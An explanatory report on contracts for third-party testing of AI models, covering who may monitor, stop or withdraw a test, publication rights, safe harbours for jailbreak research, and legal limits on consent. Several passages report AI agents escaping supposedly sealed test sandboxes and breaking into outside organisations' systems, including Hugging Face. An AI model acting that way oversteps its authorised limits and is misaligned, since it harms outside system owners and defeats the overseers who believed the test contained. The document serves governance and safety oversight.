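# Provider consent and shared terms in third-party AI testing: who may monitor, stop or withdraw a test

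## What third-party testing is and which rights are in dispute

Third-party testing of an AI model is testing by an organisation other than the company that developed it. Some tests measure whether a model could help a person build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Others check whether the model tends to deceive, or whether its refusals and misuse filters still work when a determined user attacks them. AI companies run such tests too, but unlike outside testers, they have products to launch. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that the companies then fixed.

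An outsider who wants to test a leading model in depth usually needs the company's permission. The two sides agree in advance on who may watch the test, who may halt it, whether the company can withdraw the model, and what the public gets to read. Few common rules exist for these agreements. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found mostly one-off, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see.

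The terms became news in autumn 2026, after Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI, developer of ChatGPT, promised outside reviewers much more access. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, both companies had also sought significant control over what those reviewers could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

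### The parties

The provider is the company that develops a model and controls access to it. The evaluator is the organisation that tests the model or examines the provider's safety practices. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much substantial work a model can do on its own. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is a commercial evaluator.

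Governments test models too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI has voluntary agreements that let AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test OpenAI's systems. In that role a government needs permission much as a nonprofit does, although a government can also pass a law.

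The environment operator runs the computers and networks on which the test takes place. The operator may be the evaluator, the provider or a contractor. The role has its own name here because the operator can see what the model does and can disconnect it.

The authority to design a test is separate from the authority to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a joint exercise that several governments' AI institutes held in 2025. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running the models; Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African projects, in which evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding and model access behind it never reached more than partial independence.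 This result is partly due to their definition, which counts evaluators as independent only if they can repeat and sustain their tests. The distinction is still useful for reading a contract, because an evaluator may be free to choose the questions but have no say in whether the test continues.

The last party, the outside owner, is a person or organisation whose systems a test could reach but who has no part in the testing agreement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Claude models got from supposedly sealed test environments into outside organisations' real systems.

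### Why access depends on the provider

Permission matters less for open models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, so anyone can download a copy and test it on their own machines. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through a chat product or an API (an interface through which other software sends queries). The provider controls both and can close outsiders' accounts.

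Hurel and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also gives them partial information about the model's internals, such as the probability of each output token, and may let them fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives them access to the model's weights, internal activity, training data and design documentation.

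A customer gets little more than black-box access, and a tester who sees only a model's answers can misjudge what caused them. A customer also cannot reach an unreleased model or turn off the filters on a released one. Safeguards-off testing, in which the provider disables some refusals or misuse filters so that the evaluator can measure what the model can do, therefore requires the provider's active help. Brundage and colleagues report that most evaluators had no such help at the end of 2025 and worked with the same public access as ordinary users.

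Even that access depends on the provider tolerating the tests, because researchers who probe a model risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. These risks have led to calls for a safe harbour, which is a provider's promise not to sue or suspend people who test its models in good faith and within stated rules.

The deepest form of third-party testing is the embedded assessment, in which outside staff get employee-like access to a provider's internal systems, people and documents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes the comparison with employees and describes evaluators who observe models during training, follow decisions about them and talk to staff directly. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk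 assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

OpenAI uses "embedded" more narrowly than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, and the research organisations Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*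 (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. He is right by Anthropic's definition, so a reader who sees "embedded" in an agreement should look for a list of the systems and people the assessors can access.

### One test from request to report

SecureBio's 2026 test of OpenAI's Astra model is a good case to follow because SecureBio disclosed the conditions it worked under. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives the figures.

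A test begins when the provider or the evaluator approaches the other, often shortly before a public release. Outside evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice, according to Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do. Either side can refuse at this point. If both go ahead, they need a testing agreement, which is a contract, memorandum or set of terms that specifies the questions, the model version, the depth of access and the time allowed.

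SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for SecureBio's assessment, and SecureBio reduced its scope. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Next, the provider opens access and the environment operator prepares the machines. SecureBio got four business days of access. The agreement should specify who keeps the logs during a test and who can stop a run that goes wrong. A provider that changes its mind during the test can withdraw the model or shut off the evaluator's credentials.

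The evaluator then analyses the results and drafts a report. The provider may want to read the draft, correct errors or strike out confidential details. Some contracts go further. Under one that Reuters saw, an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the company's consent. The published account may be the evaluator's own report or a few lines in the provider's system card, the document that accompanies a new model.

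A test result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the resources available. Assessments should also disclose how much time the evaluators had. SecureBio had a day less than agreed, which is on record because SecureBio reported it under AEF-1. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators work in such a rush because the companies hold all the bargaining power. That is a critic's judgement, but it fits SecureBio's case well, since the agreed time was already only a quarter of the usual minimum.

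### Staged testing

Few tests of a powerful model should start with full access and an open internet connection. Staged testing proceeds in steps, each of which gives the evaluator more access, reduces the model's safeguards or makes the environment more realistic. The term has no official definition, so it may mean different things in different agreements. A gate between two stages is a decision point with stated conditions and named parties who must agree before the test moves on.

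One of the two ways to divide testing into stages is by how far along the model is. A training checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The pre-release model comes next, which is close to the product but not yet public, and then the released model. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Some work starts even earlier. METR's assessments at OpenAI focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A provider may also use an unreleased model internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists this internal use among the areas that Apollo's team of six will examine at OpenAI over four months.

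Testing a model at one stage does not replace testing it at the next. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user, and learned how the system fitted together. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that when CAISI later attacked the released version, it found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack worked about half the time. Even tests of a released version can become outdated, because companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

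Tests also differ by environment. A sealed sandbox has no outside connection, a simulated network gives the model imitation machines and websites to explore or attack, and the live internet exposes it to machines that belong to real people. More realistic environments reveal more about how the model would behave in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. But more realistic environments put more outside owners at risk, and the summer's incidents showed that a sandbox protects them only if it stays sealed.

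The lines are independent of each other. An evaluator can run a released model in a sandbox or, at far greater risk, an early checkpoint on the live internet. A gate defined only as "stage two" does not distinguish between these tests. The gate should specify the model version, the safeguards in force and the environment, because changing any of them changes who could get hurt and who ought to have a say.

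### Five powers that contracts tend to blur

Most disputes over testing agreements concern the power to say no, and there are at least five ways of saying it.

| Power | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opting out | A test that has not begun | A provider declines to supply its unreleased model for a comparison of several companies' models. |
| Intervening | A run under way | An environment operator cuts an agent's connection after the agent starts probing a stranger's server. |
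| Withdrawing the model | The model's part in an agreed test | Halfway through a two-week test, a provider takes its model out and leaves the evaluator with one week of results. |
| Revoking access | The evaluator's ability to test | A provider disables an evaluator's credentials for every model it offers. |
| Blocking publication | A finished report or finding | A provider refuses the approval that an evaluator needs before it can release its report. |

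The powers damage the evidence in different ways. An opt-out leaves no results, but readers of the comparison can see the gap if the organisers report it. A withdrawal leaves partial results, and readers may suspect that the provider disliked them. A blocked report is worse for the public, which may never learn that the test took place. Intervention may do little damage, because the parties can repair the fault and resume the test.

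Not all five rights belong to the provider. An evaluator or an environment operator can also stop a dangerous run, often sooner than a provider monitoring remotely. If a contract lets the provider "terminate the evaluation at any time", an evaluator might accept the clause thinking it covers only emergency stops, when it also allows withdrawal and revocation for any reason.

A provider can control publication through an approval right, which lets it block a report or finding, or a redaction right, which lets it remove only defined kinds of confidential information. According to Reuters, evaluators in Anthropic's lowest access tier need approval to publish, while METR, in the highest tier, faces only narrow redactions and may dispute them publicly.

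### The reasons for control and its cost

Providers have good reasons to want these powers. Deep access exposes the most valuable things they own, and Hurel and colleagues list seven ways it could go wrong, from theft of the model to credentials that still work after a test has ended. The closest precedent they cite is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. But the threat is hard to document. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, say that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical and that their examples do not necessarily come from third-party evaluations.

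The companies also fear that embedded staff could pass trade secrets to a rival, and the remedies under discussion in October 2026 included having employees observe the evaluators. Some details would also help criminals, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason for showing them to evaluators rather than to everyone. A provider that can cut off its model in seconds may also prevent it from breaking into an outside party's system.

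The same control can weaken a test of the provider's own product. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which employees they speak to, and that its terms differ from one assessor to the next. A company may also guard as a trade secret information that an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For instance, a description of how a model earned rewards in training could interest a competitor and also explain why the model cheats.

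An evaluator's dependence on a provider may influence its report even if nobody asks for a change. An evaluator that hopes to test the provider's next model has a reason to be less critical of the current one. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. Such incentives do not prove that any particular report was softened, but outside readers cannot easily check.

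Each reason for control supports some powers better than others. Fear of a leak can justify removing a training method from a report, but it is a weak reason to suppress the finding that a model attacked a stranger's computer. Danger to the owners of outside systems justifies a fast way to stop a run, and the provider, the evaluator and the environment operator can all hold that power.

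## Authorising a test: who must agree, and to what

Testing a closed model requires the provider's permission, but other parties may also have to agree. The environment operator must accept what will run on its machines, and if the model will enter anyone else's computer, the owner of that computer must consent. The provider can give permission through its public terms of service, which allow the least, through an access programme or safe harbour, which allows more, or through a negotiated agreement, which can allow whatever the two sides agree to.

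### Public terms of service

Anyone who opens an account accepts the provider's terms, and those terms usually give enough permission for an ordinary benchmark, such as sending a model ten thousand maths questions through its API and scoring the answers. Permission becomes harder to settle when the researcher is trying to make the model misbehave.

The June 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers forbids them to reverse engineer the service or to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The terms for individual users contain the same ban and also forbid extracting output "automatically or programmatically". Read literally, this last rule prohibits scripted tests through the ChatGPT app, although the API is meant for queries from software.

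Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also prohibits jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training), but exempts people who have "prior authorization from Anthropic". Users may do security research if they own or operate the system, have its owner's authorisation, or stay within the scope of a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. The policy's rules on weapons have no matching exception, so a biologist who wants to test whether Claude could help make a virus more transmissible should get separate permission first. Anthropic also holds users responsible for what their agents do through connected tools, so an evaluator who leaves a hundred agents running overnight is responsible for what they do with those tools.

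Some software vendors forbid customers from publishing benchmark results without consent. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose published tests displeased the database company Oracle. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contains one. OpenAI's terms also have no clause on safety research or security testing, so a safety researcher who relies on the public terms is still bound by the general ban on bypassing safeguards.

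This permission is easy to lose. Anthropic may warn a user, or slow, suspend or terminate their access, on suspicion of a violation alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists "attempts to circumvent our safeguards" alongside terrorism and weapons development as conduct the company may prohibit. The rules can also change during a test. OpenAI updated its service terms on 13 November 2026 and its *Usage policies* (2026) took effect a week later, so a researcher testing throughout that month had to check the terms twice.

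### Access programmes

A provider can relax its terms for people it has vetted. Users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gives vetted security researchers more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues point out that the OpenAI programme does not cover tests outside cybersecurity. Membership may also be the wrong permission for an evaluator, because clearance to use a model to find flaws in a client's software does not obviously include permission to attack the model's own safeguards.

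Bug bounties, by contrast, invite attacks on the provider. OpenAI encourages hackers who act in good faith to report vulnerabilities through its bounty. A bounty's scope determines what it permits. Traditional bounties cover faults such as unauthorised access to accounts, which have little to do with whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

In both kinds of programme, the provider writes the rules and selects the participants. Researchers have complained that companies leave applications unanswered and that it helps to know someone at OpenAI. These complaints come from informal conversations among people in the field, so they are evidence of how the programmes look from outside but don't establish how often favouritism occurs.

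### The safe-harbour proposal

The conversations appear in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, in which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose a different arrangement. They argue that protection should depend on how researchers behave, whoever they are. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The team compared the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. For one system from each company, they checked what access outsiders could get, whether the company promised researchers any legal protection, and whether it explained account suspensions and heard appeals.

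Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and the team found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Several companies already had safe harbours, but these covered traditional security research. Meta and Anthropic also kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so either company could decide after an embarrassing finding that the researcher had never been protected.

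Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work, but withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, which makes the claim hard to check. They describe one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's accounts without explanation, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars. Longpre and colleagues concede that they spoke to researchers who had gone ahead and missed those who were deterred. They therefore probably understate how much research the terms prevent.

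A legal safe harbour is a company's promise not to sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research follows its published rules for reporting flaws. Under the proposed model wording, the company waives any conflicting terms, declares the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and gives up claims under the part of US copyright law that prohibits breaking technical locks. The risk of a lawsuit is more than theoretical. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's attempt to have a *New York Times* lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research on ChatGPT amounted to hacking.

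The technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account. A company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research, hear appeals, and reinstate people it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Researchers would have to stay within the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A researcher who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

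Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not protect criminals who call themselves researchers, because it gives nobody advance permission to do harm. Anyone who claims its protection must be able to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they followed the rules.

The reply is convincing for the legal promise, because a lawsuit comes after the event anyway. It is weaker for the technical promise, because a company suspends an account to prevent the next harmful answer, and someone who needs only one such answer will not care about a later inquiry. The paper recognises this difficulty and suggests that universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has already played this role for research on Meta's social media data. If a company refused to share responsibility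 for vetting, it could at least publish its criteria for suspensions and let outsiders review appeals.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, recorded similar requests from the public. NTIA also concluded that some parts of an AI system are sensitive enough to require vetting before anyone gets access. A safe harbour therefore suits tests of products that are already public, but does not oblige a provider to hand over an unreleased model.

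Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and, in limited cases, to academic research on model safety. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks", but made no explicit legal promise. Anthropic began paying for reports of jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics. Klyman and colleagues still found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

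In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published standard wording that any AI company can adopt. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the wording builds on earlier protections for security researchers. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* addresses the complaint about sole discretion by preventing an organisation from deciding alone that a researcher acted in bad faith, and from withdrawing protection retroactively from good-faith work. The AI version is optional, whereas HackerOne enables its older security version by default for new programmes. An organisation that has switched on the AI version needs HackerOne's staff to switch it off. HackerOne's guide lists the UK Ministry of Defence and General Motors among organisations that offer researchers a safe harbour, but lists no AI developer that has adopted the AI wording.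 In November 2026 Anthropic still required prior approval for jailbreaking by default.

### Negotiated agreements

To test an unreleased model, or a released one with its filters off, the provider and the tester need a contract or a memorandum of understanding. Templates can shorten the negotiation, but someone still has to fill in the details of each test.

A provider's public terms can override a negotiated agreement. OpenAI's service terms, for example, prevail over any conflicting agreement that governs a customer's use of its services. A standard clause could therefore override permission that an evaluator has negotiated. The testing agreement should state that it prevails over the provider's public terms and list the clauses it suspends, starting with any ban on bypassing safeguards.

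The standard terms fit early testing badly in other ways. OpenAI supplies preview and early-access services "as-is" and does not promise uninterrupted service or protection against loss of a user's content. An evaluator with five days of access could lose two to an outage and have no right to replacement days. OpenAI also indemnifies API customers against some copyright and patent claims, but the indemnity does not apply if the customer disabled relevant safety features. Safeguards-off testing involves disabling such features, so the testing agreement has to settle who bears the risk of those claims.

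The parties can set the terms for revoking access in their agreement, but if they write nothing, the provider can simply disable the credentials. An evaluator should ask for the agreement to state the grounds for revocation and a notice period, with an exception that lets either side stop a dangerous run at once. The agreement should also let the evaluator keep analysing results already collected, because a provider that ends access has no good reason to end that right.

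### What the authorisation must fix

An authorisation as vague as "Company A may test Model B for safety purposes" is likely to cause disputes. The table lists what an authorisation should specify, and which parties should agree before anyone changes it. The table combines controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend with the usual practices of security testers.

| Term | What to write down | Who must agree to a change |
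|---|---|---|
| Model version | An identifier for one fixed copy of the model, with its system prompt and settings | Provider and evaluator; also the environment operator if the new version is more capable |
| Safeguards | Each filter or refusal that is off, and each one that stays on | Provider, evaluator and environment operator |
| Tools | Every tool the model can use, such as a code interpreter or a browser | Provider, evaluator and environment operator |
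| Internet access | None, or a list of permitted addresses | Provider, evaluator and environment operator |
| Targets | Each machine the model may attack, by address, with its owner's written permission | Everyone above and the owner of any machine added |
| Staff | The people who may use the access, by name | Provider and evaluator |
| Dates | Start and end, with credentials that expire automatically | Provider and evaluator; also the owner of any outside target |
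| Weights, prompts and outputs | Where each is stored, who may read it and when it must be deleted | Provider and evaluator |

Safeguards deserve a longer entry than most drafters give them. A refusal can come from the model itself, from a separate filter that screens the user's prompt, or from the app around both, and Longpre and colleagues note that outsiders struggle to tell which. An evaluator who gets a model "without safeguards" may still be testing an undisclosed filter, and may wrongly report that the model lacks an ability the filter has hidden. Listing the safeguards that remain on prevents that error and shows the environment operator how much protection is left.

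Clauses about the evaluator's staff protect the provider against stolen or shared credentials. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the staff, assessing the evaluator's security before access begins, and checking for dormant accounts afterwards. But a provider can also use vetting to exclude critics. A fair clause lets the provider reject a person on stated security grounds and lets the evaluator propose a replacement without losing days from the test.

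The rules on data need the most care because the provider and the evaluator want opposite things. A provider worries that anyone with enough of a model's answers could use them to train a copy. Hurel and colleagues therefore propose a strict ban on the kind of output logging that such copying requires, and duties to destroy data. But an evaluator cannot defend a finding without the transcripts behind it. The agreement can satisfy both by letting the evaluator keep the transcripts that support its findings in secure storage for a fixed period, and barring it from training models on them. If the evaluator holds the model's weights, it should keep them in an environment from which nobody can export them.

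Some findings are too urgent to wait for the report. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators tell the developer about any "dual-use" capability, meaning one that could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends, within a set number of hours. They also recommend promising evaluators safe harbour for good-faith research, so that reporting quickly does not expose them to a legal claim.

A list of terms is of little use unless the agreement also specifies which changes require fresh consent. Suppose an evaluator has permission to question a fixed copy of a model about pathogens, with the biology filter off, inside a sandbox. Halfway through, it wants to add web search so that the model can look up papers. For the provider and the environment operator, this is a different test, because an unfiltered model can now send messages out of the sandbox and a search company will receive its queries.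 Both should agree before anyone connects the tool. By contrast, the evaluator could replace a sick staff member with someone the provider has already vetted just by giving notice.

### The limit of the provider's consent

A provider can authorise the use of only what it controls. A company's declaration that research on its service is "authorized" under the CFAA carries weight because the company controls access to that service, but it cannot declare the same for a hospital's server or a stranger's website. The model wording of Longpre and colleagues reflects this limit. If an outside party takes a researcher to court, the company promises only to make known that the research was in good faith.

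American law requires permission from the computer's owner. The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and it sometimes lets victims sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the offence of exceeding authorised access. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use, and the court held that misusing information open to him did not count as exceeding his access. NTIA observed that the ruling may help researchers who collect data from websites but had not fully dispelled their fears. The ruling makes a mere breach of a provider's terms less likely to count as hacking, but it does not protect an evaluator whose agent guesses a stranger's password.

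Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by using a computer with intent to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has the consent of someone who is. An AI company's consent to a test therefore does not authorise access to a computer that the company does not control. The Act also covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, including reckless ones. Parliament did not include a defence for good-faith research in the Act.

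In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The research must be designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public. The policy does not stop a system's owner from suing, and it does not bind state prosecutors. A provider's safe harbour covers only the provider's own civil claims, so it does not protect researchers from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues accept that protection from criminal charges may need legislation.

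These laws depend heavily on what a person intended or knew, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent breaks out of a test environment by itself. An evaluator who reasonably believed the environment was sealed may have committed no crime when the agent left it. That defence is much weaker if the evaluator notices the breakout and lets the run continue. The owner of the damaged system may have a claim for compensation either way.

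Penetration testers, who break into computers at the owners' request, have long had to settle who must agree to a test and what they are agreeing to. Before a test they normally get a signed document that lists the systems in scope, the permitted methods, the dates and someone to call in an emergency. They also check that the person signing has authority over those systems. If the client rents its servers, the hosting company may need to agree too.

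A case from Iowa shows why it matters who authorises a test. In September 2019 the state's court administration hired the security firm Coalfire to test its defences, and two of the firm's employees broke into the Dallas County courthouse at night. They carried a signed authorisation from the state, but the county owned the building, and its sheriff had them arrested because he believed the state had no right to authorise the break-in. Prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later.

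An evaluator who wants to test a model's hacking on the live internet can set up its own machines as targets, find an owner who will give signed permission, or use an existing bug bounty whose rules allow automated agents. A bounty authorises testing only on the systems it names, and HackerOne states that adopting a safe harbour does not widen a programme's scope. Reading public web pages generally needs no signature, so an agreement can let a model browse widely while confining its attacks to a short list of machines.

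### When the test changes under the agreement

Consent often fails because what the parties agreed to has changed. An updated model usually keeps its name, so an agreement that specifies only the name appears to cover every later version.

If a provider tightens a filter on the sixth day of a ten-day test, the evaluator's final score combines results from two systems, neither of them fully tested. Replacing the model with a stronger one is more dangerous, because the environment operator is then running a model it never assessed in a sandbox it approved for a weaker one. The provider should therefore keep the agreed version of the system available until the test ends. If it must change that version, for instance to repair a security flaw, it should notify the other parties beforehand and let the evaluator repeat some of its questions on both versions.

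The other common failure is wrongly believing that the test environment is sealed. Both sides may agree to test a model with its safeguards off because they believe it can't reach anything outside the sandbox. If they are wrong, the provider hasn't consented to the test that is actually taking place, and neither have the owners of the outside systems. The break-ins of summer 2026 began in environments that people had believed were sealed.

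A careful agreement names someone to check that the sandbox is sealed before the model starts. That person tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox by every route the model could use. A sandbox that can download software packages from a public site is not sealed. Invented targets also need checking, because a made-up company's web address may belong to a real company. The agreement should also end permission to run the model as soon as it reaches a machine that is not on the list, even if the agreed end date has not passed.

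## Common agreements for several tests or several providers

Writing an authorisation in this much detail takes time, and evaluators rarely have much. If a company gives two weeks' notice of a release and the lawyers spend a week arguing over confidentiality, half the testing time is lost. A common agreement settles the recurring questions once, either for a series of tests of one company's models or for a comparison of several companies' models.

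### Why parties want shared terms

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It predicts that companies and evaluators will spend less time negotiating if they follow a common standard. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends contract templates for the same reason, and warns that when a review is a one-off, the next one may need a completely new agreement.

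Even a small extension can depend on the provider's goodwill. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but spent six because OpenAI agreed to two more visits. A standing agreement could have given them a right to ask for more time and set a deadline for OpenAI's answer.

Without shared terms, comparisons also give companies a reason to offer evaluators less time and access. If one company gives an evaluator a month and lets it fine-tune the model, while a rival allows five days of ordinary queries, the first company's model will probably look more dangerous, because the evaluator had more chance to find what it can do. METR avoided part of this problem in its Frontier Risk Report by sending the same detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. UK AISI, a government institute, expects that agreeing on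 good practice with its counterparts abroad will make their evaluations easier to compare.

Shared terms also make it harder for a provider to avoid scrutiny through negotiation. If each review needs the company's approval, the company may approve only the reviews it expects to pass, a concern Charnock and colleagues raise about one-off assessments. A company can still refuse to sign a shared agreement, but once it has agreed to a test before every major release, it has to break that commitment to avoid one.

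### NIST's ARIA agreement

Few testing agreements are public. One exception is the *Data Transfer Agreement for Proprietary Software, Proprietary Data, and Non-Proprietary Data* from the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST wrote it for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a research programme on how AI systems affect their users. The form leaves the provider's name blank, so every company starts from the same text.

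The tests are mild. A provider submits a text chatbot for one or more of three tasks, which NIST calls TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Path Finder. NIST then checks whether the chatbot works as claimed, has red teamers attack its safeguards, and observes how ordinary people use it. The research cannot serve as a certificate, and the provider may not claim that the government endorses its product.

The provider keeps the model on its own servers. It gives NIST access credentials and connecting software that lets test users reach the chatbot from a website run by NIST or its contractor. The chatbot must be able to return to the same starting state for each session, and that state must not change during the research. The chatbot may not adapt from one session to the next, and the provider's staff may not write any of its answers. These requirements largely prevent the system from changing partway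 through a test.

NIST may use the software and credentials only for the research project and may share them only as the agreement allows. It must delete them within 60 days of the project's end, but may keep one secure copy to prove it followed the rules. It gets no administrator privileges and may not change anything on the provider's systems. A contractor can coordinate the users and anonymise the logs, but NIST remains responsible for its obligations.

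The agreement does not expressly give anyone ownership of the chatbot's answers. It labels them "non-proprietary", and its only intellectual property clause gives NIST the rights to inventions by its own employees. The permissions to publish matter more in practice. NIST may release the anonymised conversations, the scores and its analysis without the provider's approval, and may share the data with other companies in the programme. The provider may also record the conversations, but may publish only its own chatbot's side of them, and only after the project ends. The agreement does not ban using the published answers to train another model, so a company worried about imitators would want to add a ban.

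The agreement expires on 1 February 2027 unless either side ends it earlier with 30 days' notice. If the provider leaves, NIST must stop using the chatbot within 30 days of the notice. NIST may keep using answers generated before the termination took effect, so a provider that dislikes the early results cannot withdraw them.

The agreement does not cover live monitoring, or pausing or stopping a run. It names no emergency contact and sets no deadline for reporting an incident. In practice the provider could switch off its server and NIST could take down the website, but the agreement does not specify when either may do so or who decides whether to resume. These omissions are tolerable for a meal-planning chatbot that can produce only text. If someone reused the agreement to test an agent with a web browser, the only agreed way to stop the test would be to give 30 days' notice.

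The form also has no clause giving it priority over the provider's public terms of service, even though ARIA's red teamers deliberately attack safeguards.

### Minimum conditions and industry guidance

The ARIA form governs one programme. Other proposals set conditions that any provider and evaluator could write into their own contract.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio followed in its test of Astra. AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, training details, the company's own test results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well. Access therefore depends on the question under study,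 so an evaluator can't demand everything and a provider can't offer the same limited access for every test.

Evaluators can add their own terms. SecureBio does not let developers redact its results to conceal poor performance. It also keeps some of its test tasks private, so a company cannot prepare a model for them. In 2026 the Forum published further conditions for embedded assessments. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators should have full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, avoid significant commercial ties to the company, and accept no payment that depends on the outcome.

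The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its guidance on third-party assessments describes what these companies do or have considered doing. The Forum states that these are current practices, not prescribed standards.

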